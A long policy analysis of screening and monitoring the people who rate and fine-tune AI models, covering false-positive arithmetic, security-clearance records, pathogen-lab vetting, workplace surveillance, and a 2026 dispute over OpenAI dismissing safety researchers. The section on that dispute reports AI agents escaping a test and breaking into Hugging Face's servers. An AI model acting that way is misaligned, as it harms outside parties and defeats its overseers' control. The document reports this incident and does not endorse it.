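A hypothetical rater in Nairobi works from home for an American supplier on a project that may last a week. Investigators cannot visit her neighbors, and she has never met her project lead.

| Instrument | Could it work for her? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and document check | Yes, within minutes | Stolen identities, altered video and borrowed accounts |
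| Criminal-record check | In part | Each country keeps its own files, and she may have to request the certificate herself |
| Credit check | Rarely | Many people have no credit file, and the evidence for such checks is weak anyway |
| Integrity or personality questionnaire | Yes | A chatbot can answer it, and a translated test needs new validation |
| Psychologist's interview | By video | It needs someone who knows her language and culture, and costs too much for a week's work |
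| Polygraph | No | The examiner has to be in the room |
| Reports by colleagues | Barely | Nobody knows how she normally behaves |
| Continuous record checks | Seldom | Few countries would give a foreign company a live feed of police or court data |
| Activity-monitoring software | Yes | She can use a second device that the software doesn't cover |

Of these, the identity check offers the most for its cost. Commercial systems compare a face on camera with the photograph on an official document and check for signs of forgery. Baweja and colleagues caution that accuracy may vary between demographic groups and types of document. They recommend that a trained person make the final decision and that employers keep another method available for people the software fails to recognize. Without these safeguards, an honest rater at a supplier that recruits from dozens of countries could lose the job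 because of an unfamiliar identity card.

One check at sign-up is not enough, because a verified worker can lend or sell the account. A supplier could repeat the face check at unpredictable moments during paid work. The supplier should not rely on a computer's location, because someone in another country can operate it remotely. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison, kept company laptops in her home so that North Korean workers could operate them from abroad. More than 300 American companies believed they had hired people in the United States.

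Criminal-record certificates are less informative than they appear. Kenya and the Philippines, two countries with many data workers, issue them to people who apply. But a certificate covers only offenses that the issuing country recorded, and it can include a conviction for peaceful protest, which is not evidence of dishonesty. Limited records are also a problem when vetting employees, since many engineers at American AI companies grew up and first worked in other countries.

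Colleagues could observe raters if a supplier kept a small group of them on its most sensitive subjects for months at a time. They would not need to share an office, since Anthropic kept in daily contact with its regular raters in 2022 through a messaging service.

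## False positives and who bears them

Any test that catches saboteurs also flags people who would never sabotage anything. When saboteurs are rare, nearly everyone the test flags is harmless, even if the test is fairly good.

### What a flag means

Suppose a company screens N people and a share b of them would do the harm. The test flags a share s of those (its sensitivity), which gives N × b × s wrongdoers. The other N × (1 − b) people are harmless, and the test flags a share f of them, its false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged person is a wrongdoer is the number of flagged wrongdoers divided by everyone flagged. N cancels out, which leaves

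P(wrongdoer, given a flag) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of ordinary misconduct at work, b was 10%, s was 60% and f was 20%, so 25% of flags were right. If the same test were used to detect something that only one person in 10,000 would do, about one flag in 3,300 would be right.

The National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a more accurate test than it thought realistic. If the examiner sets the threshold to catch most spies, 8 of the 10 fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees, so about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a threshold set to protect the innocent, only 39 loyal employees fail and about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council judged both outcomes unacceptable for the Energy Department's laboratories.

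### Raters and fine-tuning staff

The more sensitive setting has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 16%. We generously assume that an AI company's checks perform as well, and that 4 of a supplier's 20,000 raters are saboteurs. That rate, one in 5,000, is twice the working annual figure for trusted staff.

The test then flags about 3 saboteurs and 3,200 harmless raters, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. Among 300 fine-tuning staff, it flags about 48 harmless people. If one in 5,000 fine-tuning staff is also a saboteur, there is a 94% chance that none of the 300 is.

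A flag on an engineer is no more likely to be right than a flag on a rater, but the company can do more to follow it up. One person could interview 48 engineers, for two hours each, in two and a half weeks. The same person would need more than three years to interview 3,200 raters, and nearly all of them would have left by then.

The response a flag justifies also depends on the possible harm. If an engineer could do $100 million of damage, the earlier illustrative figure, a one-in-1,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $100,000, well above the cost of an interview. For a rater who could do $100,000 of damage, the same chance is an expected loss of $100, about what Mercor's experts earn in a day on average. Turning away a harmless rater for more than a day would therefore cost that person more than the expected damage. The supplier would lose little, because it could give the work to somebody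 else.

A second test reduces false positives. The table assumes that both tests have the same error rates and that the company acts only if someone fails both.

| Rule for flagging someone | Saboteurs flagged, of 4 | Harmless raters flagged | Harmless staff flagged | Chance that a flagged rater is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 3.2 | 3,199 | 48 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails two independent tests | 2.6 | 512 | 8 | 1 in 200 |
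| Fails two overlapping tests | 2.9 | 1,600 | 24 | 1 in 560 |

Even if the tests were independent, meaning that failing one made a harmless person no more likely to fail another, a company would have to require six failures in a row before a flag was more likely to be right than wrong. About three quarters of the saboteurs would pass at least one of the six tests and avoid being flagged.

Real tests usually overlap. An anxious person may do badly on both a polygraph and a questionnaire about emotional stability. An unpaid hospital bill appears in a credit report and comes up again in an interview about money. A saboteur can also use one stolen identity with a clean history to pass both the criminal check and the credit check. The last row of the table assumes that a harmless person who fails the first test has a 50% chance of failing the second, and that a saboteur who fails the first has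 a 90% chance.

The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine tests but found no serious study of doing so. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failure as a reason to investigate, but never as grounds for action against an employee. A follow-up interview has a similar weakness, because an engineer can explain a debt and produce the paperwork but has no way to rebut a suspicious personality score.

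### Whom clearance officials stop

Security clearances provide the best records of whom screening rejects, but those records are poor. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. The records also can't show how many of the people refused were harmless, because nobody learns what they would have done with access. They do show how often further review upholds an initial suspicion.

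In 2010 William Henderson, a retired investigator, described on ClearanceJobs what typically happened to 150,000 completed investigations of defense contractors' staff. Officials approved 142,000 and referred the other 8,000 for closer review because of adverse information. About five in six of those 8,000 people eventually got or kept their clearance. Of the roughly 1,350 who did not, about 500 had never answered the notice that set out the case against them. Half of the 1,700 people who did answer succeeded. A rater on a week-long project would have little reason to answer such a notice, so many mistakes would go uncorrected.

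Few of the 1,350 could have been future spies. Known spying by cleared Americans runs at about one case per million people a year. Even if the people refused were a hundred times as likely to spy, refusing all 1,350 would prevent about one case over the following decade. The refusals may well have kept out careless or dishonest people, which is also one of the system's purposes.

A quick check stops far more people than a full investigation does. In 2008, officials refused 39% of applicants a temporary clearance, which they grant after initial checks. Some employers hire only people who have this clearance, so an applicant could lose the job before anyone finished investigating. AI suppliers that hire within days could run only quick checks.

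Financial problems are the most common reason for refusing a security clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2018* (2018) counted 1,224 Defense Department appeals that involved finances, 144 for criminal conduct and none for allegiance to the United States. Financial problems still outnumbered all other grounds combined among the 627 appeals that ClearanceJobs reviewed for 2025. Yet debt is a poor guide to misconduct at work or to recent spying.

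Some of these debts come from bad luck. *Security Cases* (2017), a list of Energy Department decisions, describes someone who had not paid the bills from a 2012 hospital stay. Officials questioned the person in July 2016 about these debts and about broken promises to deal with them. Six months later a judge decided to restore the person's access. Most appeals fail, however. According to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022), 127 of the 462 people (27%) who appealed to the Defense Department's hearings office in 2021 won.

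**Foreign ties.** Security clearance officials treat relatives and contacts abroad as a possible means of pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence and Security Clearance Determinations* noted in 2006 that the best linguists and regional experts almost always have such ties. AI companies face the same problem, since a rater who can tell whether an answer about Iranian politics sounds right in Persian probably has family or friends in Iran. The rules can also be hard to predict. The Federation's *Foreign Influence, Israel and the Security Clearance Process* reports that the lawyer Sheldon Cohen, after reviewing many cases involving ties to Israel, complained of "arbitrariness and unpredictability".

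The best statistics on foreign-born staff are more reassuring. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) covers Navy and Marine Corps clearances from 2017 to 2019. Officials refused or revoked clearance in 0.56% of cases involving service members who were not US citizens at birth, and in 0.52% of other cases. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. But the services had already screened these people at enlistment, so the result is weak evidence about a company that recruits foreign citizens directly.

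**Mental illness.** People very rarely lose a security clearance because of mental health treatment. DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025) gives figures from the Pentagon's vetting agency for 7.7 million decisions between 2012 and 2023. About 142,000 of them raised a psychological concern, and fewer than one in 100 of those ended in a refusal or revocation. Nobody lost clearance solely for seeking treatment. According to the agency's fact sheet, DCSA (2024), the usual problem was avoiding necessary care or ignoring medical advice.

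For most people with a psychological history, the harm is extra questioning and worry. FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process* describes a survey in which nearly two thirds of respondents feared that their mental health history could play a role in the clearance investigation. A private supplier could harm applicants more than the government does, because it can drop them without a review or an explanation.

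**Old or inaccurate criminal records.** After the September 2001 attacks, the United States began background checks on port workers. Workplace Fairness' *Security Screening Process Flawed, Leaves Dockworkers Jobless* summarizes a report that found half of the FBI's criminal records were incomplete or out of date. Some workers failed the check because their records listed an arrest but not its outcome. Workers who challenged inaccurate information won almost every time, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Scorecard on the Post-9/11 Port Worker Background Checks*.

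That success rate comes mostly from hundreds of workers whom the project represented. Workers with good cases and free legal help are especially likely to win, so the rate doesn't mean almost every refusal was a mistake. But workers who gave up may have had equally good cases. People who have recently left prison are still automatically refused at first, whatever their offense. The Center for Employment Opportunities, a group that helps former prisoners find work, says most who appeal succeed.

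### Unequal error rates

A screen can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group. Polygraphs may do this because truthful members of stigmatized groups can react as liars do, according to evidence cited by the National Research Council. Other checks may do it through the criteria they use. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021) describes how rules about debt, drugs and criminal records could disadvantage Black applicants, in addition to any bias among the officials who apply them.

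The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Lo and her colleagues found no conclusive difference by race or sex in the Navy's decisions. They suggest that standard procedures, mostly without direct contact with the applicant, may have prevented such a difference. PERSEREC (2024), a later study of 437,162 people across the Defense Department, found statistically significant but weak links between unfavorable outcomes and both race and sex. Race and sex also affected how long a decision took, and delay alone could end a rater's chance of joining a short project.

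The clearance process doesn't include questions about race. *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends letting applicants volunteer this information for a separate, independent analysis. An AI supplier could do the same with its raters, as long as nobody who makes decisions about a rater can see that rater's answers.

Unequal errors do more harm when suppliers' tests overlap. If every supplier buys the same credit report or personality test, a person wrongly rejected by one will probably be rejected by the others too.

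### When the panel changes, so does the model

In most jobs, a company that wrongly rejects a worker can hire someone equally skilled instead. But raters' opinions are part of what the company is paying for, so wrongly rejecting some of them can change the model.

Suppose that 20% of the 20,000 raters belong to one group, such as people with close family abroad. A test flags 30% of that group and 12.5% of everyone else, or 16% overall. If the company drops everyone the test flags, the group shrinks from 4,000 to 2,800 and the rest from 16,000 to 14,000, so the group's share of the panel falls from 20% to about 17%.

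On most questions, it hardly matters if false positives slightly reduce a group's share of raters. Ali and colleagues found that Black participants rated answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, but models trained on the two groups' ratings differed by only 4.7 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, a drop from 20% to 17% would change such a model by less than 0.2 points.

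The effect is larger when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 90% of the group and 40% of everyone else prefer answer B to answer A on a question about duty to one's parents. The original panel splits evenly. After the screening, B's share drops to 48.3%, and the reward model scores A higher by about 0.07. If a model initially gave each answer half the time, then by the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, with the drift penalty again at 0.1, perfect training would raise A's share to about 66%, and real training would raise it less.

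On that question, the screen has slightly more effect than a saboteur on a team of 40 who always votes for A, since he would cut B's share only to 48.75%. The 4 saboteurs among the 20,000 could not noticeably shift an open vote, though they might still plant a backdoor. The screen would also push in the same direction on every project that used it.

Paid panels already overrepresent educated people who write good English, and a three-point change in a panel's makeup is small compared with that bias. Losing raters from a group matters more on subjects where that group is already scarce. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that a rater's background seems to matter most when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic posts.

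A company could try to restore the group's share of the vote by counting each remaining member's vote 1.25 times, but this would not restore the group's range of opinion. If the screen removed the members with the most debt or the closest ties abroad, the remaining members may have different views from those removed.

Asking a model to stand in for the missing raters looks worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested how models judged texts while posing as members of particular groups. When models trained to follow instructions did this, their judgments moved closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most clearly on offensiveness. In most of the comparisons in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. Suppliers recruit many data workers in that region, and quick background checks work badly there.

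### Saboteurs who pass

Reducing false positives also lets more spies through. At the National Research Council's stricter threshold, 8 of the 10 spies pass, and someone who passes has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. At the more sensitive setting, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,200. The sensitive setting makes more sense for fine-tuning staff, who can do great harm and are few enough to interview, as long as a flag leads only to questions. For raters, almost any setting that catches saboteurs would reject too many harmless people.

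Quick checks flag too many people and also miss some they should flag. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* cites an official letter about 486 contractors whom the Defense Department refused clearance in 2017. The department had earlier given 165 of them temporary clearance, and 151 of those people had concealed a problem that the first checks failed to find.

Someone who passes vetting can also keep their access after they stop qualifying for it. About two million people held port-worker cards in June 2025, and GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026) found a risk that people with revoked cards could still get into ports. An AI company would run the same risk if it kept an engineer's access open after withdrawing her certification.

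The greater danger is that managers trust everyone who has passed screening and check their work less carefully. Suppose that review by a colleague stops nine in ten sabotage attempts, and that screening keeps out half of the saboteurs. Screening then halves the number of successful attempts, provided review stays as strict as before. If reviewers relax and stop only eight in ten attempts, the benefit of screening disappears. If they stop only seven in ten, sabotage succeeds 50% more often than with no screening.

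## What vetting and monitoring do to a workforce

Vetting also affects the people who pass it. They may hide an illness to keep their access, resent the surveillance, or move to an employer that asks fewer questions. If enough of them react in these ways, the company could become less secure.

The closest precedent for AI companies is a debate among American biologists after the anthrax letters of 2001. Most scientists who handled dangerous pathogens did unclassified work, often at universities that had long shared materials and results. Screening like that used for nuclear weapons staff would therefore have been a much bigger change for them than for the weapons staff.

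### Screening scientists who handle pathogens

After the 2001 anthrax attacks, Congress tightened control of "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list. Anyone who wants to work with them must pass an FBI check for serious crimes, illegal drug use, terrorist ties and a few other disqualifying facts. The FBI repeated the check every five years at first, and has done so at least every three years since the rules changed in 2012. In 2008, when the FBI named the Army scientist Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, officials considered going further and copying the nuclear programs.

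In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended against a national personnel reliability program. The board listed the qualities it would want in a scientist, such as sound judgment and freedom from coercion, and then looked for ways to measure them. It found little evidence that any test used in the nuclear programs would identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests could detect major mental illness but probably not malicious intent. The board called credit reports "essentially meaningless" because graduate students and tenured professors have such different finances.

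NSABB also expected a program to drive people away. Talented young scientists can choose other fields, and some research might move to countries with looser rules. Those who stayed might become isolated from other biologists, which could make an insider attack more likely. NSABB offered no data for this last point. It concluded that a program could do more harm than the insiders it was meant to stop, and recommended close-knit teams, attentive laboratory leaders and thorough calls to previous employers.

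Later that year, a National Research Council committee reached similar conclusions in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). It reported that the government had refused only 192 of 31,349 applicants, or 0.6%. NSABB took the low rate as a sign that laboratories were already weeding out unsuitable people, but the committee pointed out that an overly lax check would produce the same figure. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won, although appeals could correct only factual errors. The committee wanted appeals to also consider circumstances, such as how long ago an offense occurred.

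The Ivins case is the best argument for a stricter program. NSABB issued its report without a briefing on how the Army had managed Ivins. Someone who followed up on his medical records in time could have taken him off anthrax work without having to predict a crime. The Army and the Energy Department were already running reliability programs for pathogen work at some of their laboratories, so such programs were feasible there at least.

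NSABB's description of pathogens also gives some support to stricter screening. A scientist can grow a large quantity from a sample too small for anyone to notice it missing, so counting the stock protects pathogens less well than it protects warheads, and it matters more who has access. According to Imperiale's summary in *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*, participants at NSABB's public consultation had little enthusiasm for the main alternative, the two-person rule.

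The government eventually compromised. Both advisory bodies had suggested ranking the pathogens by danger, and President Obama ordered this in 2010. A rule in the Federal Register (2012) requires laboratories to assess people before giving them access to the most dangerous group, called Tier 1, and to keep monitoring them afterward. These requirements took effect in April 2013. Tier 1 includes the anthrax bacterium and the foot-and-mouth virus.

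The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* requires laboratories to give staff ways to report worrying behavior in themselves and their colleagues. Each laboratory designs its own suitability program, and the rules don't override employment or privacy law. An AI company could borrow this approach by reserving the most intrusive checks for the few people with the most dangerous access.

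Most of the evidence on how screening affected research comes from the earlier rules. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues examined publications on anthrax and Ebola and found that the number of papers and new authors had grown since 2002, so the predicted exodus had not happened. However, each paper took roughly two to five times as much research money as before. The rules may have caused some of that increase, but the government was also spending heavily on the field, and new laboratories are expensive.

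The absence of attacks does not show whether the 2012 rules work. If an attack happened once every 30 years on average, there would be a 72% chance of a decade without one, even without the new rules. The worst known anthrax failure since then came from an unreliable method for killing the spores, not from disloyalty, so better vetting would not have prevented it. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had for years been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it.

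### Why people hide illness

American pilots need a medical certificate to fly and can lose it over some diagnoses. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 of them for a study published in 2022. About 56% said they had avoided medical care in some way because they feared losing the certificate. About 46% had sought informal advice instead of a proper consultation, and 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but even half these rates would mean examiners often work from incomplete information.

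In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings copilot, deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he hid this from the airline. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his career, and noted that he had no insurance against the loss of income. Stricter reporting by his doctors might have stopped him, but the threat of losing his license also gave him a reason to conceal his illness.

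Soldiers also give different answers when their names are attached. In a 2011 study, Christopher Warner and colleagues compared the Army's routine health screening of a brigade returning from Iraq with an anonymous survey of the same brigade. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. One in five of those with signs of depression or post-traumatic stress said they had been uncomfortable answering the routine screening honestly.

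Most of the direct evidence on concealment by nuclear staff is about drugs. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission figures, at least a quarter of the drug-testing violations at American power plants are attempts to cheat the test. Many people who need a security clearance worry about their mental health history, although people very rarely lose a clearance or are denied one because of it. A company therefore can't prevent concealment just by being lenient, because employees also have to believe that it will be.

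A rough calculation can compare this harm with the benefit of screening. Suppose that 30 of 300 fine-tuning staff become depressed in a given year, that half would normally get treatment, and that fear of screening keeps a fifth of that half from seeking it. Three more people then go untreated each year. At the working rate of one case of serious insider harm per 10,000 people a year, a team of this size would have one case every 33 years. Even perfect screening would therefore leave about 100 people untreated for each case it prevented. The company would have made these people worse off, though few depressed people are dangerous to anyone else.

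The job itself may make some raters and red-teamers ill. *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide for OpenAI, through the supplier Sama, for take-home pay of less than $2 an hour. Several said the work had scarred them. In a lawsuit in Kenya over Facebook moderation, a psychiatrist examined 144 former moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them. They were suing and many had watched violent videos, so they are not typical of people who train chatbots. Anthropic's red-teamers in 2022 generally said they had enjoyed the work, according to Ganguli and colleagues, who had warned them about its content in advance.

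A red-teamer who starts having nightmares has good reason to keep quiet if a fitness review could end her contract. In the Energy Department's program, temporary removal is not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay, but a contractor paid by the hour loses her income as soon as she is removed. A supplier could offer counseling that is kept confidential from whoever assigns the work, and let people switch to milder material at the same pay. Both would make distressed workers more likely to ask for help.

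### What electronic monitoring does

Employers can count keystrokes, record screens, time tasks and log every website a worker visits. On average, this monitoring doesn't seem to improve performance. In 2023 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and found almost no correlation between electronic monitoring and performance (−0.01), and a small positive correlation between monitoring and stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

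Rudolf Siegel and colleagues had combined 70 samples a year earlier and found the same two figures. They also found slightly more misconduct among monitored workers, with a correlation of 0.09. Monitoring therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misconduct between workers, and the correlation may exist partly because employers install monitoring where people already misbehave.

An experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues avoids that problem. They gave 200 American employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. The people who believed this cheated more. Thiel's team thinks surveillance makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct because someone else is policing it. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. Cheating on a short task is similar to clicking at random or pasting work into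 a chatbot, but very different from sabotaging a model.

Monitoring works better when it records the misconduct itself. Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%. The software could catch waiters because a stolen payment leaves a trace in the till. The closest equivalent to that trace for raters is a working speed too fast to be possible.

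An experiment at a telephone fundraising company, reported by Daniel Nagin and colleagues in 2002, suggests that workers' response to monitoring depends on how they regard their employer. Callers earned more for each pledge they recorded, and the company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. It secretly varied how many false pledges it told callers about. Some callers faked more pledges when they thought checks had become rarer, but many did not. Those who thought the company treated its staff badly were more likely to fake more.

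### Watching the raters

In July 2025 xAI told the tutors who train Grok to install Hubstaff, a time-tracking program, *Business Insider* reported. The program could record which websites and applications they used and take screenshots. xAI said it wanted to see more clearly what tutors did each day and how well their work matched the company's priorities. Many tutors used their own computers, and some objected in the company's chat system. One called the program "surveillance disguised as productivity". After the reporters asked for comment, xAI let tutors who had requested a company computer wait until they received it before installing the program.

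Screen recording was already routine on some labor platforms. OpenAI and Anthropic both found raters on Upwork in 2022. Freelancers there who log hourly work with the site's time tracker let it take a screenshot about every ten minutes and count their keystrokes and mouse clicks. Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start work through Mercor.

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to monitor raters. They pay by the hour for work they can't see, they hold clients' secrets, and some workers share accounts or let a chatbot do the job. But a screenshot of a personal computer may show a medical appointment, a bank balance or a message to a union organizer. A supplier could avoid much of this by having raters work inside a browser window it controls and recording only that window. Like most monitoring software, this would miss a chatbot on a second screen.

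Time limits may do more damage than screenshots. Raters who evaluated Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic told *The Guardian* in 2025 that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 or less. If a careful answer takes 25 minutes, a rater who guesses will fare better under that limit than a conscientious one. The company may then blame hurried work on unreliable raters when its own time limit caused it.

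### Whether low pay and surveillance create insiders

Jerald Greenberg's 1990 study is the classic evidence that pay affects honesty. A manufacturer cut wages by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. At one, managers explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while at the other they said little. Theft rose at both plants compared with a third where pay stayed the same, but it rose much more where managers had said little. Three plants are a small sample, but the result suggests that an unpopular measure does less harm when the employer explains it.

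Grievances also motivated most of the computer sabotage that Keeney and colleagues studied, usually after a dismissal or another event at work. In September 2025, two months after the argument over Hubstaff, xAI laid off about 500 tutors, roughly a third of the team. Judging by those sabotage cases, a sudden layoff seems more likely to trigger sabotage than monitoring by screenshot. A company should therefore close accounts promptly when people leave and check the last work they submitted.

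None of this shows that poor treatment turns raters into saboteurs. Millions of people work for low pay under surveillance without sabotaging anything, and most who retaliate probably do it by working less carefully. But it would not take much of an increase to cancel the benefit of a weak screen. If a screen stops a share s of would-be saboteurs and resentment raises their number by a share x, the screen backfires when

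x > s / (1 − s)

A screen that stops half of the people who would do harm backfires only if the resentment it causes more than doubles their number. One that stops 10% backfires if resentment increases their number by more than 11%. Nobody has measured this increase for any kind of AI worker, and the National Research Council's committee found no clear evidence that intrusive hiring checks change how people behave once hired. The risk of a backlash is therefore a reason to avoid checks that catch almost nobody, but a weaker argument against a good identity check, which few honest people would resent.

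### Recruiting people from abroad

American AI companies depend heavily on people with ties to other countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, but investigators would still have to look into time spent abroad for most of the people a company wanted to hire.

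AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warns that full background checks might be impossible for a large fraction of the people a secret government AI project would want. It cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. The estimate counts researchers worldwide by where they took their first degree, so the share at American companies may be lower. The article also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who expects top engineers to join a startup if the government tells them to live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, replies in the article that the strictest measures would apply only to small groups working directly with the most valuable model files.

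Among Americans who began spying after 1990, 58% had relatives or close friends abroad, according to figures the National Research Council's committee took from Herbig's study. Such ties would be a useful warning sign in a workforce where few people have them. But if 70% of a company's researchers have them, flagging everyone who does would single out most of them and, at Herbig's rate, still miss about four in ten spies. Foreign ties might be more common among the company's spies than among those Herbig studied, but they would also be more common among its honest employees.

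Suspicion can also make people want to leave. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated many academics over their links with China. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States. Researchers with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond, and the respondents were reacting to criminal investigations, which are much more frightening than a company's questions. Still, the survey suggests the damage extends well beyond the people under investigation.

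A broad restriction can be worse for a workforce than screening people individually. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. Its own foreign employees lost access too, regardless of what a background check would have shown about them. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

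Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to a person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy a model's files or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. These tiers resemble those in the pathogen rules and would spare most recruits a long investigation. But the proposal is meant mainly to stop secrets from leaving the company, so applying it to the people who decide a model's values would need a separate reason.

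### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can also use rules about trust against employees who raise concerns, or employees may believe that they do. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

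In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

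Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the policies for the METR investigation were still taking shape while Korbak was working under them. Balesni had been seeking agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he consulted his managers, believed that senior leaders supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to act, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information.

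OpenAI disputes this. In a statement on October 9, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Each side has an obvious interest in its own version, and OpenAI has not said publicly which documents or messages broke which rule. It may have good reasons, such as protecting the information in question. A company also can't let each employee decide which secrets to share with outsiders, however good the cause. But whether the researchers were unreliable depends on whether the rules were clear at the time, and the two sides disagree about that.

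Activity-monitoring software would not resolve the disagreement. A log would record that Wang opened an executive's email and that Korbak sent messages to METR, but the entries would look much the same whether or not they acted in good faith. A fair procedure, like the Energy Department's written notices and hearings, would help more. The three researchers say that no one ever presented them with one allegation now in circulation, about a memo to the board.

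OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that managers were already annoyed with him for warning board members about weak security against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal. If his account is right, the company treated an employee who had raised security concerns as an insider threat.

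Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak up. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also asked that it keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 public commitment to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

Even a modest loss of confidence could make misconduct much less likely to be reported. Suppose three employees notice that a colleague has slanted a model's training data, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that the company hears about it is 88%. If fear of the consequences cuts each person's chance to 20%, the company's chance of hearing about it drops to 49%. The effect is worse if the person responsible is an executive, since employees then have to report the problem to the people who could dismiss them.

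## What the law allows and what AI companies now do

The Energy Department runs its Human Reliability Program under its own regulations and can consult government files. An AI company could not simply copy the program, because a private employer has to follow employment and privacy laws written with ordinary jobs in mind. These laws mostly block the parts of nuclear vetting with the weakest evidence behind them, such as the polygraph, and allow identity checks, reference checks and supervision of the work.

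### Vetting an engineer in San Francisco

Suppose a company in San Francisco is vetting a new engineer who will choose training data, and it follows the nuclear vetting sequence as closely as it can. Before making an offer, it may verify her identity, test her skills and call her references. It may also give her a written integrity test, because the federal ban on lie detectors applies only to machines. In Massachusetts, state law bans written integrity tests too.

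Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask job applicants medical questions or require medical examinations until it has made a conditional offer. Courts have treated some psychological tests as medical examinations, so the rule can cover those too. California's Fair Chance Act also bars most questions about criminal records until a conditional offer.

The company also usually can't require US citizenship, as a nuclear clearance normally does. Federal immigration law bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires them to. People on temporary work visas lack that protection, but civil rights law forbids rejecting them because of their national origin.

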